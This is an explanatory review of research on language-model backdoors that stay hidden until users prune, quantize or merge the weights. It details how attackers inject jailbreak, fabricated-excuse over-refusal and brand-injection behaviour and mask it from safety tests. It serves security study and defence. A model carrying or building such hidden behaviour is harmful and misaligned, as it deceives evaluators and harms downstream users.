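# Pruning-activated attacks: language models that turn malicious only after users prune them

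## How pruning works and why it gives an attacker an opening

In a pruning-activated attack, someone alters a language model before release so that it behaves well as published but misbehaves once a user prunes it. Pruning sets some of a model's weights to zero so that it takes less computing power to run. In *Fewer Weights, More Problems*, Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025) built the first such attack on large language models. They trained harmful behavior into weights that pruning tends to keep and masked it using weights that pruning tends to remove.

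A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. They sit in large matrices, and running the model mostly consists of multiplying by them. Each row of a matrix multiplies each number from the layer below (an input feature) by a separate weight, then adds up the products to give one output. The models that Egashira and colleagues at ETH Zurich attacked have seven to nine billion weights. At the usual 16 bits each, eight billion weights fill about 16 gigabytes of memory. A weight of zero adds nothing to the sum, so if enough weights are zero, and the software and the chip can exploit the zeros, the model needs less memory and may run faster.

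Sparsity is the percentage of weights that pruning removes. The user chooses it, and 50% is a common target in research on pruning without retraining. Structured pruning removes whole blocks of a network, which suits the hardware but usually loses more accuracy or requires long retraining. Unstructured pruning removes individual weights. It loses less accuracy and generally needs no retraining, so it is practical for the attack's intended victims, who download a model and want to fit it onto their own machines.

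Unstructured pruning leaves scattered zeros, which chips handle badly. As a compromise, 2:4 pruning zeroes two of every four consecutive weights, a pattern that some hardware can run faster. This can reduce quality, because the rule sometimes removes a weight that unstructured pruning would have kept.

### Scoring and thresholding

The pruning methods relevant to the attack work in two steps. Scoring gives every weight a pruning score, which estimates how much the model's performance would drop without it. Thresholding then zeroes the lowest-scoring weights until the model reaches the chosen sparsity. Some methods also need calibration data, which is sample text that the user runs through the model to see which weights matter in practice. A few hundred passages are enough. The ETH experiments used 512 at a time, from either C4, a collection of web text, or WikiText, which comes from Wikipedia.

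Magnitude pruning, the oldest and simplest of the three methods that Egashira and colleagues target, needs no calibration data. It scores each weight by its absolute value, |W|, and compares all the weights in a layer with one another.

Wanda scores each weight as |W| · ‖X‖, the weight's absolute value times the norm of the input feature it acts on. The norm is the square root of the sum of the feature's squared values across all positions in the calibration text. A small weight on a strong input can therefore outrank a large weight on an input that is nearly always close to zero. Wanda compares weights only within a row of the weight matrix, so every output loses the same share of its weights.

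SparseGPT has the most complicated score:

|W|² / diag((XᵀX + λI)⁻¹)

Here X is the table of input features over the calibration text, with one column per feature. XᵀX records how strongly each pair of features varies together, λ is a constant that keeps the matrix inversion stable, and "diag" picks out the inverse's diagonal entry for the weight's own feature. The inverse accounts for redundancy: if other features carry nearly the same information as this one, the entry is large and the score drops, since the other weights could compensate for the loss. SparseGPT works through the matrix in blocks, typically of 128 columns. In each block, it scores the weights, zeroes the lowest-scoring ones, and then adjusts the surviving weights to keep the layer's output close to what it was. The other two methods leave the surviving weights unchanged.

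The formula simplifies to the square of Wanda's score when λ is 0 and XᵀX is diagonal, meaning that no two features vary together. The diagonal entry for each feature is the sum of its squared values, ‖X‖². Inverting a diagonal matrix inverts each entry, giving 1/‖X‖², and dividing |W|² by that gives |W|² · ‖X‖². Squaring positive numbers does not change their order, so within any one group of weights the two methods would then remove the same ones.

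A row of four weights shows how the methods can still part ways. At 50% sparsity, two of the four have to go.

| Weight | Input norm | Magnitude score | Wanda score | SparseGPT score, simplified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| −0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.0025 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.16 |

Magnitude pruning removes 0.1 and 0.2. Wanda and the simplified form of SparseGPT both remove −0.5 and 0.2. The 2:4 rule would not change these results, because the row is exactly one group of four. All three methods remove 0.2 and keep 0.9, so an attacker who cannot tell which method a user will choose should look at those two weights.

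The methods agree much more on real models than in this row, where the input norms differ a hundredfold. In *All-in-One*, a later paper from the same group, Zhan, Egashira and colleagues (2026) compared the weights each method removes in layer 14 of two models. In Qwen3-4B, Wanda's selection overlapped with that of magnitude pruning by 91.7% and SparseGPT's by 91.0%. In Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 94.2% and 92.5%. Two unrelated choices of half the weights would overlap by about 50%. The full rankings also agree closely, with rank correlations of 0.91 to 0.96 between each method's scores and plain magnitude. The researchers found similar agreement in the other layers.

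Pruning gives an attacker an opening because the methods are public and their choices are largely predictable. Anyone who has a model can work out in advance, at least roughly, which of its weights a user's pruning will delete, and one set of scores predicts the choices of all three methods fairly well. The attacker can use weights that will probably be deleted to hold something they want present during testing and absent after pruning.

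### What the attacker controls and what the user tests

Egashira and colleagues' threat model, their assumptions about what each side knows and can do, is fairly modest. The attacker controls the weights before release, either as the model's original maker or as someone who trains an existing open model further and uploads the result to a public hub such as Hugging Face. The attacker knows the common pruning methods and can run them, but does not know which one the user will pick, at what sparsity, or with what calibration data. After the upload, the attacker has no control, and the user sets off the attack by pruning the model with standard tools.

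In a pruning-activated attack, the victim triggers the malicious behavior by pruning the model to cut costs. The model can then misbehave on ordinary prompts. This differs from a jailbreak, in which the user is the adversary and tries to get the model to ignore its safety training. It also differs from an ordinary backdoor, which activates only when the model's input contains a particular phrase or pattern.

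Safety testing misses this attack because the tests are run on the published model, while users deploy a pruned one. A hub or a careful user may run a full set of safety evaluations on the published weights, and the results will be accurate for those weights. Zhan and colleagues even assume that anyone who doubts the evaluation report can rerun the tests and get the same results. But the user then changes a fifth or a half of the weights and still relies on a report about the original model. Testing the pruned version would close this gap, so the attack depends on users assuming that pruning affects little besides efficiency.

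They had some grounds for doing so. Researchers on image models had studied pruning as a defense that removes existing backdoors, and others have since tried the same on language models. But Egashira and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Wei and colleagues, which showed that removing a carefully chosen set of weights can break a language model's safety training. The experimenters chose those weights themselves, whereas a pruning-activated attack has to work with whatever weights an unsuspecting user's software selects.

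### The precedent in image classifiers

The idea predates its use on language models. In *Stealthy Backdoors as Compression Artifacts*, Tian, Suya and colleagues (2021) built image classifiers with a backdoor that is inactive in the full-size model and activates when someone compresses it, either by pruning or by quantization (storing the weights at lower numerical precision).

Their scenario has three parties. A malicious trainer produces the model. A tester, such as the maintainer of a model repository, checks it with the best available backdoor detectors but does not know anyone will compress it. A deployer downloads the approved model, compresses it to fit a phone or similar device, and confirms that it is still accurate, but runs no security tests. To build the backdoor, the trainer stamps a small pattern on some training images and uses loss functions (the quantities that training minimizes)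 designed to make the pattern cause a chosen misclassification only in the compressed model.

In most settings the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time, with little effect on accuracy for normal images. Two detectors were unlikely to flag the models before compression: Neural Cleanse, which tries to reconstruct the trigger pattern, and MNTD, a classifier trained on many clean and backdoored models to tell them apart. As a simple defense, Tian and colleagues recommended testing the model after compression, in the form in which it will run.

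Their attack depended on some conditions that the ETH attack does not. Someone still had to show the deployed model an image with the pattern on it. The pruning version also assumed that the trainer knew which automatic compression tool the deployer would use and which pruning method that tool relied on, whereas Egashira and colleagues target three methods at once.

The 2021 work limits what Egashira and colleagues can claim to have done first. They write in their introduction that they investigate "for the first time" whether an adversary can exploit pruning to trigger malicious behavior, which is too broad on its own. In their list of contributions, they correctly narrow the claim to the first pruning-activated attack on large language models. Zhan and colleagues, who include four of the five people on Egashira's paper, cite both the 2021 work and the ETH attack as earlier demonstrations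 on pruning.

### Whether people still prune this way

*Fewer Weights, More Problems: A Practical Attack on LLM Pruning* bases its claim that the attack is practical largely on vLLM, a popular open-source engine for running language models. Egashira and colleagues describe magnitude pruning, Wanda and SparseGPT as vLLM's three default pruning algorithms, and cite the engine's more than 50,000 GitHub stars as a sign of how many people could be exposed.

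In 2025 that was close to what vLLM's own documentation offered. A companion library, LLM Compressor, does the compression, and vLLM's pages for it listed weight pruning with SparseGPT and magnitude pruning, in both 2:4 and unstructured formats. They did not list Wanda. An earlier edition of vLLM's *Compression Schemes* also offered 2:4 sparsity through SparseGPT.

The project has since dropped nearly all of it. According to vLLM's release notes, version 0.19.0 of the engine, from April 2026, removed the 2:4 integration and its kernels, the low-level routines that made the pattern run fast. The current edition of *Compression Schemes* warns that LLM Compressor no longer supports sparse compression, including 2:4, citing a lack of "hardware support and user interest". One edition of vLLM's *What is LLM Compressor?* still listed SparseGPT in its table of algorithms above the same warning. A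 September 2026 copy of that overview, for version 0.13.0 of the library, no longer lists SparseGPT, and the eight remaining entries are all for quantization. The project's mid-2026 README also names only quantization algorithms.

Lost accuracy explains the lack of interest. *SlideSparse*, by Chi, Zou, Wei and colleagues, notes that NVIDIA's hardware for 2:4 sparsity doubles throughput, but that the strict 50% pruning it requires cut a Qwen3 model's reasoning accuracy from 54% to 15%. Few people will accept that loss for the extra speed. The ETH group had the same problem with magnitude pruning, and left the 50% setting out of its attack experiments because it reduced even an untampered Qwen model to 0% on several benchmarks.

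The attack's practical reach has probably shrunk since the paper came out. Current releases of vLLM and LLM Compressor no longer offer the supported route that the threat model assumes. Older releases still work, though, and anyone can run the original Wanda and SparseGPT code. Red Hat's *Supported model compression workflows*, which covers the company's own packaged version of LLM Compressor, also still lists SparseGPT. An engine without sparse support can load the pruned model, since zeros are ordinary numbers. But it will store and multiply those zeros like any other numbers, which saves neither memory nor time and removes most of the reason to prune.

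Version 0.13.0 of LLM Compressor has since added REAP, a pruning method for mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many small sub-networks (experts) but uses only a few of them for any given token. REAP uses calibration data to score whole experts and deletes those with the lowest scores. The examples in vLLM's *REAP Expert Pruning* include a 30.5-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with 128 experts per layer, of which 8 are active per token, pruned to 25% and 50% sparsity. An attacker could presumably estimate these scores in advance too, and hide a repair in the experts most likely to be deleted. Neither ETH paper tests this. The attack by Zhan and colleagues comes closest because it also targets the removal of entire layers, but none of the models in the two papers has experts.

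## How the attack is built and how well it worked

Egashira and colleagues build the attack in three steps. They estimate which weights a user's software will remove, inject the harmful behavior, and then repair the model so that it looks clean until someone prunes it.

### Estimation, injection and repair

The attacker first runs sample text through the clean model and computes a Wanda score for every weight. The attacker can use these scores for the other two methods as well, because all three rank weights in much the same order. The scores can still differ from the user's, because the user will prune a model that two rounds of training have altered. The user may also calibrate on different text, so in their experiments the researchers computed the attacker's scores on C4 and pruned with WikiText.

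The injection set is the half of the weights with the highest scores. The attacker trains only these weights on examples of the harmful behavior. Since the experiments prune at most 50% of the weights, even the most heavily pruned model should keep nearly all of the injection set. After this training, the model shows the harmful behavior even without pruning and would fail a safety test.

The repair set is the 1% or 5% of weights with the lowest scores. The attacker now freezes everything else and trains these weights so that the model gives good answers to the same kinds of prompt. In the jailbreak version, the training data pairs each harmful question with a compliant answer, used for injection, and a refusal, used for repair. The weights in neither set, 45% to 49% of the total, keep their original values.

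Both rounds of training minimize a loss of the same form:

L = L_task + λ · D_KL(original, attacked)

L_task is the standard cross-entropy loss, which falls as the model gives more probability to the answers in the training data. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the attacked model's word-by-word predictions differ from the original model's on ordinary prompts, and is zero when they are identical. The constant λ sets the weight of this penalty. Without the penalty, training on a narrow set of examples could easily make the model worse at everything else, and people would not want to download it.

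An example with invented numbers shows how the cancellation works. Suppose that raising one of the model's internal outputs makes it more likely to answer a harmful question instead of refusing. Injection changes some large weights so that together they raise this output from 0 to 0.6. Repair then changes twenty small weights so that each contributes −0.03, for a total of −0.6, which brings the output back to 0. When the user prunes the model, the small weights are removed but the large ones remain, so the output rises to 0.6 again. In a real model, the behavior depends on many outputs in many layers, and the cancellation is less exact.

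### Why the repair set has to be small

Pruning has to remove the repair whichever method and sparsity the user picks. Pruning at 20% removes roughly the lowest-scoring fifth of the weights. If the repair set took up the lowest 30%, a third of it would survive and still partly cancel the malicious behavior. A repair set of 1% or 5% leaves a wide margin for error, and the attacker needs some of it because repair training raises the scores of the weights it changes. Egashira and colleagues found a noticeable increase, but most of the repaired weights still ranked low enough for pruning to remove them.

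In most settings, pruning removed more than 99% of the repair set. The share was lowest under SparseGPT 2:4, at about 92% to 94%. SparseGPT adjusts the surviving weights as it works through a matrix, and the researchers suggest that this may make its scores match the attacker's estimate less closely. The 2:4 pattern alone does not explain the lower share, because Wanda 2:4 removed over 99% in four of the five models. Pruning was also somewhat harder to predict for OLMo-2-7B than for the other models, and magnitude pruning at 20% removed 95.5% of its repair set.

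The required size of the repair set depends on the behavior. The researchers varied the set's size and measured the attack success rate (ASR), the share of test prompts on which the model shows the attacker's chosen behavior.

- **Jailbreak** (answering harmful questions): repairing 1% of the weights was generally enough to bring the unpruned model's ASR back down. At 10%, the ASR after pruning fell noticeably.
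- **Over-refusal** (declining harmless questions): the repair needed at least 5% of the weights.
- **Content injection** (working a chosen word into answers): a larger repair set lowered the ASR both before and after pruning, so the attacker has to trade a clean-looking published model against a strong attack.

Egashira and colleagues offer a hypothesis for these differences. The original model could already refuse harmful questions, so repairing a few weights can restore that behavior. Writing a useful answer is harder than refusing, so undoing over-refusal requires repairing more weights. Inserting a brand name is new to the model, which may learn the behavior only superficially, and a larger repair then weakens that behavior permanently. The hypothesis fits the three patterns, but the researchers did not test it separately. For the main experiments, they repaired 5% of the weights for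 jailbreak and over-refusal, and 1% for content injection.

### The test design

The experiments covered instruction-tuned versions of five models: Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-2-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B. The researchers built a separate attacked model for each behavior and pruned it in seven ways: magnitude pruning at 20%, and Wanda and SparseGPT each at 20%, 50% and 2:4. This gave 105 combinations of model, behavior and pruning method. They also pruned the clean models in the same ways, which matters because pruning alone can weaken a model's safety training.

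The attack success rate (ASR) measures something different for each behavior, so a 60% ASR for one is not equivalent to 60% for another. The jailbreak test gave each model 300 harmful requests. GPT-4.1-mini, another language model, rated the harmfulness of each answer from 1 to 5, and a 4 or 5 counted as a success. The tests for the other two behaviors used 1,500 ordinary questions. For over-refusal, GPT-4.1-mini decided whether each answer was a refusal, and only refusals that gave a reason counted. The training data for this behavior encouraged plausible excuses, such as citing "proprietary content agreements" when declining to name three South American countries. For content injection, an answer counted if it contained "McDonald's".

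### The main results

The table gives the ASR in percent for the paper's three main models, with the clean model's ASR under the same pruning in brackets.

| Behavior and model | Unpruned | Magnitude 20% | Wanda 50% | SparseGPT 20% | SparseGPT 2:4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak, Qwen | 9.3 (7.7) | 95.7 (8.0) | 93.0 (22.0) | 78.7 (9.0) | 50.7 (25.0) |
| Jailbreak, Llama | 2.0 (7.3) | 92.3 (9.0) | 92.3 (16.3) | 22.0 (6.0) | 19.3 (18.7) |
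| Jailbreak, OLMo | 3.0 (3.0) | 94.3 (2.7) | 80.7 (3.7) | 92.7 (3.3) | 70.7 (17.0) |
| Over-refusal, Qwen | 1.1 (0.4) | 93.9 (0.3) | 98.4 (1.7) | 51.3 (0.9) | 40.9 (2.8) |
| Over-refusal, Llama | 0.5 (0.5) | 95.5 (0.3) | 97.3 (2.9) | 70.4 (0.3) | 21.4 (2.9) |
| Over-refusal, OLMo | 2.1 (2.5) | 92.7 (2.1) | 97.2 (4.1) | 78.8 (2.6) | 47.9 (8.7) |
| Content injection, Qwen | 0.1 (0.0) | 92.2 (0.0) | 99.5 (0.0) | 24.9 (0.0) | 34.7 (0.1) |
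| Content injection, Llama | 0.1 (0.0) | 94.3 (0.0) | 98.8 (0.0) | 9.1 (0.0) | 4.7 (0.0) |
| Content injection, OLMo | 0.9 (0.0) | 61.5 (0.0) | 96.6 (0.1) | 11.0 (0.1) | 9.0 (0.0) |

Before pruning, the jailbreak version of Qwen gave harmful answers to 9.3% of the requests, close to the clean model's 7.7%. Pruning half its weights with Wanda raised that rate to 93.0%. The same pruning raised the clean model's rate to 22.0%, so the attack accounts for about 71 percentage points of the final figure.

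Magnitude pruning and Wanda triggered the attack reliably in most cases, but SparseGPT did not. Across all five models, the attack success rate (ASR) passed 50% in 79 of the 105 combinations. SparseGPT accounted for 23 of the other 26, which is about half of the 45 combinations that used it. The remaining three were content injection under Wanda at 20%.

Some of these attacks failed. After SparseGPT 2:4 pruning, the attacked Llama had a jailbreak ASR of 19.3%, against 18.7% for a clean Llama pruned the same way, a difference of two answers out of 300. Under the same pruning, the attacked Mistral had a lower jailbreak ASR than the clean one, at 55.7% against 62.3%. Averaged over the five models, the content injection ASR was 98.1% after Wanda at 50% and 14.1% after SparseGPT 2:4.

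Errors in predicting which weights SparseGPT will remove cannot explain most of its resistance to the attack. In the jailbreak version of Llama, SparseGPT and Wanda, both at 20%, each removed 99.7% of the repair set, yet the ASR was 22.0% after SparseGPT and 93.3% after Wanda. A more likely cause is that SparseGPT adjusts the surviving weights to keep each layer's output close to what it was before pruning, which included the effect of the repair. In the invented example, SparseGPT would delete the twenty small weights and then alter the others in a way that pushes the 0.6 back towards 0.

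One side effect fits this explanation. After pruning with SparseGPT 2:4, the jailbreak version of Llama also refused 30.7% of harmless questions, up from 3.9% before pruning. A clean Llama pruned the same way refused 2.9%. The repair had trained the model to refuse, and some of the effect of that training seems to have remained after pruning removed the weights that held it.

With Wanda, the attack success rate for content injection on OLMo was 27.3% at 20% sparsity and 96.6% at 50%, although pruning removed nearly the same share of the repair set (96.4% and 97.8%). The few repaired weights that survive pruning may have a disproportionate effect. Repair training raises the scores of the weights it changes, so the weights it changed most may be the most likely to survive. If so, the average accuracy of the attacker's estimate of which weights will be pruned would matter less than whether pruning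 removes the few most heavily trained ones.

In the abstract, Egashira and colleagues report success rates of "up to" 95.7% for jailbreak, 98.7% for over-refusal and 99.5% for content injection. Each figure comes from the best combination among the three models in the table. Mistral and Gemma did marginally better on jailbreak and over-refusal, at 96.3% and 98.8%. Egashira and colleagues also write that the pruned models "consistently" show strong malicious behavior after any of the three pruning methods. This is fair for magnitude pruning and mostly fair for Wanda, but it overstates the results for SparseGPT.

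One later study reproduced the main effect. Zhan and colleagues rebuilt the attack to compare it with their own and measured an attack success rate of 0% before pruning and 67% after pruning with Wanda at 20% sparsity. The original paper reports 63.5% for content injection in Llama, which is Zhan and colleagues' default setup. The reproduction is not independent, because most of the same researchers worked on both papers.

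### Would anyone notice before pruning?

To pass inspection, the published model has to behave well and remain useful. Before pruning, none of the fifteen attacked models had an ASR more than about two points above its clean counterpart, and some jailbreak versions looked safer than the originals. Llama's jailbreak ASR was 7.3% for the clean model and 2.0% for the attacked one. The clean Mistral gave harmful answers to 43.7% of the requests and the attacked one to 6.7%, so someone looking for a safer Mistral might well choose the attacked version. The repair did not make the jailbreak models refuse everything. Before pruning, they turned down less than 4% of harmless questions.

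Usefulness fell a little more. The researchers measured it on five benchmarks: MMLU (general knowledge), ARC-Challenge (science questions), HellaSwag (everyday common sense), HumanEval (programming) and GSM8K (grade-school math problems). Most averages moved by about a point or less. The content injection version of Llama, for example, averaged 67.1, against 67.3 for the clean model. Mistral's content injection version dropped more, from 58.2 to 54.5.

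An average can also hide a large drop on one test. The jailbreak version of Qwen fell from 80.1 to 68.5 on GSM8K, while its scores on most other benchmarks hardly changed. The paper's summary gives this model an average of 70.1, close to the clean model's 71.2, but the individual scores in its detailed results average 68.4. Someone who cared about math would probably notice a loss of nearly twelve points but have little reason to suspect an attack, because further training often makes a model worse at something. The claim that the attack is stealthy therefore holds for safety testing, but somewhat less well for anyone who compares the model's score on each benchmark with the original model's.

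### Would anyone prune this heavily?

Some of the highest attack success rates come from pruning that damages the model so much that few users would deploy it. The clean Qwen's average benchmark score fell from 71.2 to 57.0 after Wanda at 50% and to 37.6 after Wanda 2:4, which also left it with a score of 4.9 on the programming test. Wanda 2:4 cut the clean Llama's average from 67.3 to 22.1. The pruned Llama solved 1.6% of the math problems and scored 26.8 on MMLU, where guessing would give 25. After the same pruning, an attacked Llama still produced answers that the judge rated as harmful for 63.7% of the requests.

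The researchers left out magnitude pruning at 50% because of such damage, but they applied that standard unevenly. The clean Llama averaged 22.5 after magnitude pruning at 50%, slightly better than the 22.1 under Wanda 2:4, which they kept. The clean Gemma averaged 56.6 after the same magnitude pruning, well above its scores under either 2:4 method. This inconsistency probably doesn't make the attack look much stronger, since many of its weakest results come from 2:4 pruning. But a good part of the tests used models too damaged to be useful.

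At 20% sparsity, Wanda left every clean model within a point of its original average score, and the attack still worked. Across the five models, the attack success rate was 87.3% to 96.3% for jailbreak and 91.1% to 95.2% for over-refusal. Content injection was much less reliable, at 27.3% to 75.5%. The attack therefore does not need heavy pruning, at least when the user chooses Wanda. But users gain little from such light pruning, because chips process scattered zeros inefficiently.

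A user who checks only accuracy after pruning might not catch the attack either. At 50% sparsity under Wanda, the jailbreak version of Qwen averaged 55.2, less than two points below the clean model pruned the same way. The gap was wider for Llama, at 38.6 against 44.8, but the user would need a pruned copy of the clean model to see it.

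## The related attacks on quantization and on several transformations at once

Quantization is a more common way to shrink a model than pruning. It keeps all the weights but rounds them, for example from 16 bits to 4, which shifts most of them slightly. The ETH group showed in 2024 that these small shifts can trigger hidden behavior, and a year later it showed the same for pruning. Both attacks are transformation-activated, meaning the harmful behavior appears only after the user changes the released weights.

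### Rounding as the trigger

*Exploiting LLM Quantization* (Egashira, Vero et al., 2024) presented the first quantization attack on large language models, adapting a method that others had used on small image classifiers. The attacker first trains a harmful model and computes, for each weight, the range of values that round to the same result. The attacker then trains the harmful behavior away, moving any weight that leaves its range back to the nearest edge, a technique called projected gradient descent. The published model behaves well, but quantizing it produces exactly the same model as quantizing the harmful one.

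Suppose a format can store only whole numbers, so any weight between 1.5 and 2.5 rounds to 2. Take ten weights that each multiply an input of 1, and suppose the model misbehaves when their sum is 20 and behaves well when it is 16. The harmful model has all ten weights at 2. The attacker lowers each to 1.6, which brings the sum to 16, and publishes the model. When the user quantizes it, all ten weights round back up to 2 and the sum returns to 20. If good behavior required a sum of 12, each weight would have to fall to 1.2, which is outside the range that rounds to 2. The ranges may therefore be too narrow for the attacker to make the model behave well before publishing it, but in the experiments they were wide enough.

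The study targeted three formats that come with Hugging Face's Transformers library: LLM.int8(), NF4 and FP4. Each divides the weights in a block by the block's largest absolute value, called the scale, and rounds each result to the nearest value on a fixed list. The edges of a weight's range are the midpoints between neighboring values on the list, multiplied by the scale. The attacker leaves the largest weight in each block unchanged to keep the scale the same. To make the attack work on all three formats with one model, the attacker keeps each weight within the overlap of its three ranges.

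The clearest results came from models that write code. The original StarCoder-3B produced code without the tested vulnerabilities 70.5% of the time. The attacked version did so 82.6% of the time before quantization and 2.8% after quantization with LLM.int8(), so a user comparing the two models before quantization would have preferred the attacked one. In Gemma-2B, the share of answers mentioning "McDonald's" rose from 0.1% to 74.7% under FP4 quantization. The over-refusal attack had a weaker effect, peaking at 39.1%.

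When Egashira and colleagues repaired StarCoder-1B without enforcing the ranges, the gap in code security between the full and quantized models disappeared. Wider ranges also seem to allow a larger gap. Phi-2 has more large weights than StarCoder-1B, which made its ranges almost twice as wide, and its largest gap was 80 percentage points, compared with 56 for StarCoder-1B.

### Formats that optimize their own scale

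The 2024 method does not work on GGUF's k-quants, a family of formats that store weights in roughly 2 to 6 bits. GGUF is the file format of llama.cpp and ollama, two popular programs for running models on personal computers. *Mind the Gap* (Egashira, Staab and colleagues, 2025) cites more than 70,000 k-quant models on Hugging Face. Third parties often quantize models and upload the results, so an honest volunteer could activate an attack for everyone who downloads that copy.

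A k-quant searches for the scale, and in some versions an offset, that minimizes rounding error in each small group of weights. Every weight in the group affects the result, so changing one can change how the others round. The attacker can no longer fix the scale by freezing a single weight, or compute the exact range within which each weight can change without altering the quantized model.

*Mind the Gap* replaces the exact ranges with estimates based on the rounding errors. The attacker quantizes the harmful model and compares each weight with its rounded value. During repair, each weight may move only between its original value and its rounded value. In the whole-number example, a weight of 2.3 that rounds to 2 could move anywhere between 2 and 2.3. Moving a weight closer to its rounded value usually leaves the rounding unchanged, though a shift in the scale can still change it.

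To limit such shifts, the researchers froze the weights that most influence the scales, about a fifth of the total. For content injection on Llama-3.1-8B with one 4-bit format, freezing raised the attack success rate (ASR) from 4.7% to 78.1%.

When an attack targets several formats at once, one format may round a weight up while another rounds it down. The two estimated ranges then meet only at the weight's current value, so the attack cannot change the weight. The researchers therefore widened the smaller ranges and accepted that some weights would round differently.

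They then built one attacked Llama-3.1-8B model for each behavior, each meant to cover nine k-quant formats. The share of secure code fell from 100% before quantization to between 11.3% and 44.4% after it, depending on the format. Content injection rose from 0.9% to between 23.9% and 85.9%, and over-refusal from 1.6% to between 21.1% and 31.7%. In a separate jailbreak test on four smaller models, 4-bit quantization raised the attack success rate from at most 14.7% to between 75.0% and 93.7%.

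The method worked less well on GPTQ, which uses calibration data to adjust the weights it has not yet rounded. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, quantizing with GPTQ cut the share of secure code from 96.0% to 42.6%, but content injection reached only 1.1%. Outside the ETH group, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) also tried to strengthen quantization attacks. In *Adversarial Contrastive Learning for LLM Quantization Attacks*, they changed the training loss to widen the gap between the probabilities of harmful and benign answers.

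### Outliers that erase other weights

*Widening the Gap* (Zhan, Egashira and colleagues, 2026) exploits the scale itself instead of relying on ranges. Many quantization methods set the scale by the largest weight in a block, so one very large weight (an outlier) makes the rounding coarser for all the others.

A simple 4-bit format might store each weight as a whole number from −7 to 7 times a step size. If the largest weight in a block is 0.7, the step is 0.1, and weights of 0.3 and −0.2 are unchanged. If the attacker adds a weight of 14 to the block, the step becomes 2, and both smaller weights round to zero.

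The attacker chooses which blocks get an outlier, and so which weights quantization effectively prunes. According to *Widening the Gap*, the attack works on GPTQ, AWQ and GGUF's I-quants, more sophisticated methods on which earlier attacks failed.

### Why the attacks do not transfer

The range-based quantization attacks use the same weights for both benign and harmful behavior. Each weight's benign and harmful values are close enough that rounding can turn one into the other. The pruning attack assigns the two behaviors to different sets of weights and does not limit how far the weights in either set may move.

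An attack designed for one transformation has little effect under another. In the *All-in-One* experiments by Zhan and colleagues, the pruning attack reached an ASR of 67% after Wanda pruning at 20% sparsity, but only 8% after 4-bit NF4 quantization. The outlier attack reached 96% under NF4 and 1% under Wanda. This is probably because rounding leaves most of the pruning attack's repair in place, while Wanda removes low-scoring weights throughout the model rather than the particular blocks that must be erased for the outlier attack to work.

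Quantizing a model after pruning it offers little protection, because pruning has already removed the repair. When Egashira and colleagues tested this on the jailbreak version of Qwen2.5-7B, the ASR was 76.7% after Wanda 2:4 pruning and 69.3% after they also quantized the model to 4 bits with GPTQ.

An attacker who does not know whether the victim will prune or quantize would want a model that turns malicious after either. The existing methods are hard to combine because the range-based attacks confine every weight to a narrow interval, while the pruning attack needs its repair weights to change freely.

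### One model for many transformations

*All-in-One*, from October 2026, drops these specialized techniques and trains directly for the result the attacker wants. It minimizes

L_ben(θ) + Σ λ_T L_mal(T(θ))

Here θ is the set of released weights, and T(θ) is what they become after a transformation T. L_ben is low when the released model behaves well, and L_mal is low when the transformed model misbehaves. The sum covers every transformation the attacker targets, and λ_T sets how much each one counts.

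Training with the real transformations would be impractical. There are too many methods and settings to cover, and rounding gives training no useful signal about which way to move a weight. Zhan and colleagues therefore replace each transformation with a cheap change to the weights that roughly imitates it:

- **Quantization:** random noise, scaled to the typical size of the weights in each layer. Measured rounding errors roughly follow the same bell curve.
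- **Unstructured pruning:** zeroing the smallest weights, with the sparsity drawn at random. This also approximates Wanda and SparseGPT.
- **Layer removal:** skipping randomly chosen layers, since the attacker cannot predict which ones a user's software will pick.
- **Merging:** scaling down the attacker's own changes and adding noise.

Merging combines the weights of two models, usually fine-tuned versions of the same base model. If the base weights are θ₀, the attacker's changes are Δ₁ and the other model's changes are Δ₂, a simple merge gives θ₀ + αΔ₁ + (1 − α)Δ₂. With α at 0.5, the user gets half of each set of changes. The attacker does not know Δ₂, so they train with noise in its place. The model learns to behave well with all of Δ₁ and badly with only part of it.

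The researchers attacked Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-4B, Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-4-mini. They tested jailbreak, content injection and a backdoor that makes the model answer in Chinese when a prompt contains a certain phrase. Each attacked model was supposed to turn malicious after any of thirteen transformations (five quantization, five pruning and three merging). The attack success rate exceeded 20% in 137 of the 156 combinations of model, attack and transformation. But 20% is a low threshold, and the rate reached 50% in only about two-thirds of the combinations.

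The table shows the pruning results for the two main models as ASR percentages. ShortGPT deletes the layers with the lowest influence scores, and LaCo merges consecutive layers into one. Both are structured methods, and here each removed three layers, roughly a tenth of the model.

| Pruning method | Jailbreak, Llama / Qwen3 | Content injection, Llama / Qwen3 | Backdoor with phrase, Llama / Qwen3 |
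|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 / 5 | 1 / 5 | 0 / 3 |
| Magnitude 20% | 95 / 90 | 98 / 99 | 96 / 97 |
| Wanda 20% | 94 / 77 | 47 / 27 | 46 / 50 |
| SparseGPT 20% | 83 / 80 | 15 / 26 | 71 / 39 |
| ShortGPT 10% | 95 / 89 | 5 / 19 | 50 / 23 |
| LaCo 10% | 80 / 74 | 5 / 36 | 8 / 26 |

Magnitude pruning, which the training imitates directly, produced an ASR of at least 90% for every model and behavior. Layer removal was the least reliable trigger and accounted for 10 of the 19 settings where the ASR did not exceed 20%. For content injection, layer removal exceeded 20% in only two of eight settings.

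Part of this weakness comes from targeting all the transformations at once. A Llama model trained to target only layer removal had a content injection attack success rate of 74% under ShortGPT, compared with 5% for the combined attack. The researchers gave layer removal less weight in the combined objective because it made training less stable. Combining the targets reduced success under unstructured pruning only slightly, from 50% for the specialized attack to 47% for the combined one under Wanda.

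The jailbreak figures are not directly comparable with those from the 2025 pruning study. *All-in-One* counts any answer that is not a refusal as a success, while the earlier study required a harmfulness rating of 4 or 5 out of 5. The rise from 22% to 83% for Llama under SparseGPT at 20% may therefore partly reflect the looser standard. Content injection allows a fairer comparison, because both studies search the answers for the same name. After Wanda at 20%, the specialized pruning attack succeeded 67% of the time, compared with 47% for the combined attack.

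The combined attack's success also depends on how much the user prunes. For content injection on Llama, Wanda gave an ASR of 2% at 10% sparsity, 47% at 20%, and 98% at both 30% and 50%. The ASR at 10% was probably so low because the training never imitated pruning that light. At 20% sparsity, the ASR also varied with the calibration data, from 27% with WikiText to 65% with the Pile, another large text collection.

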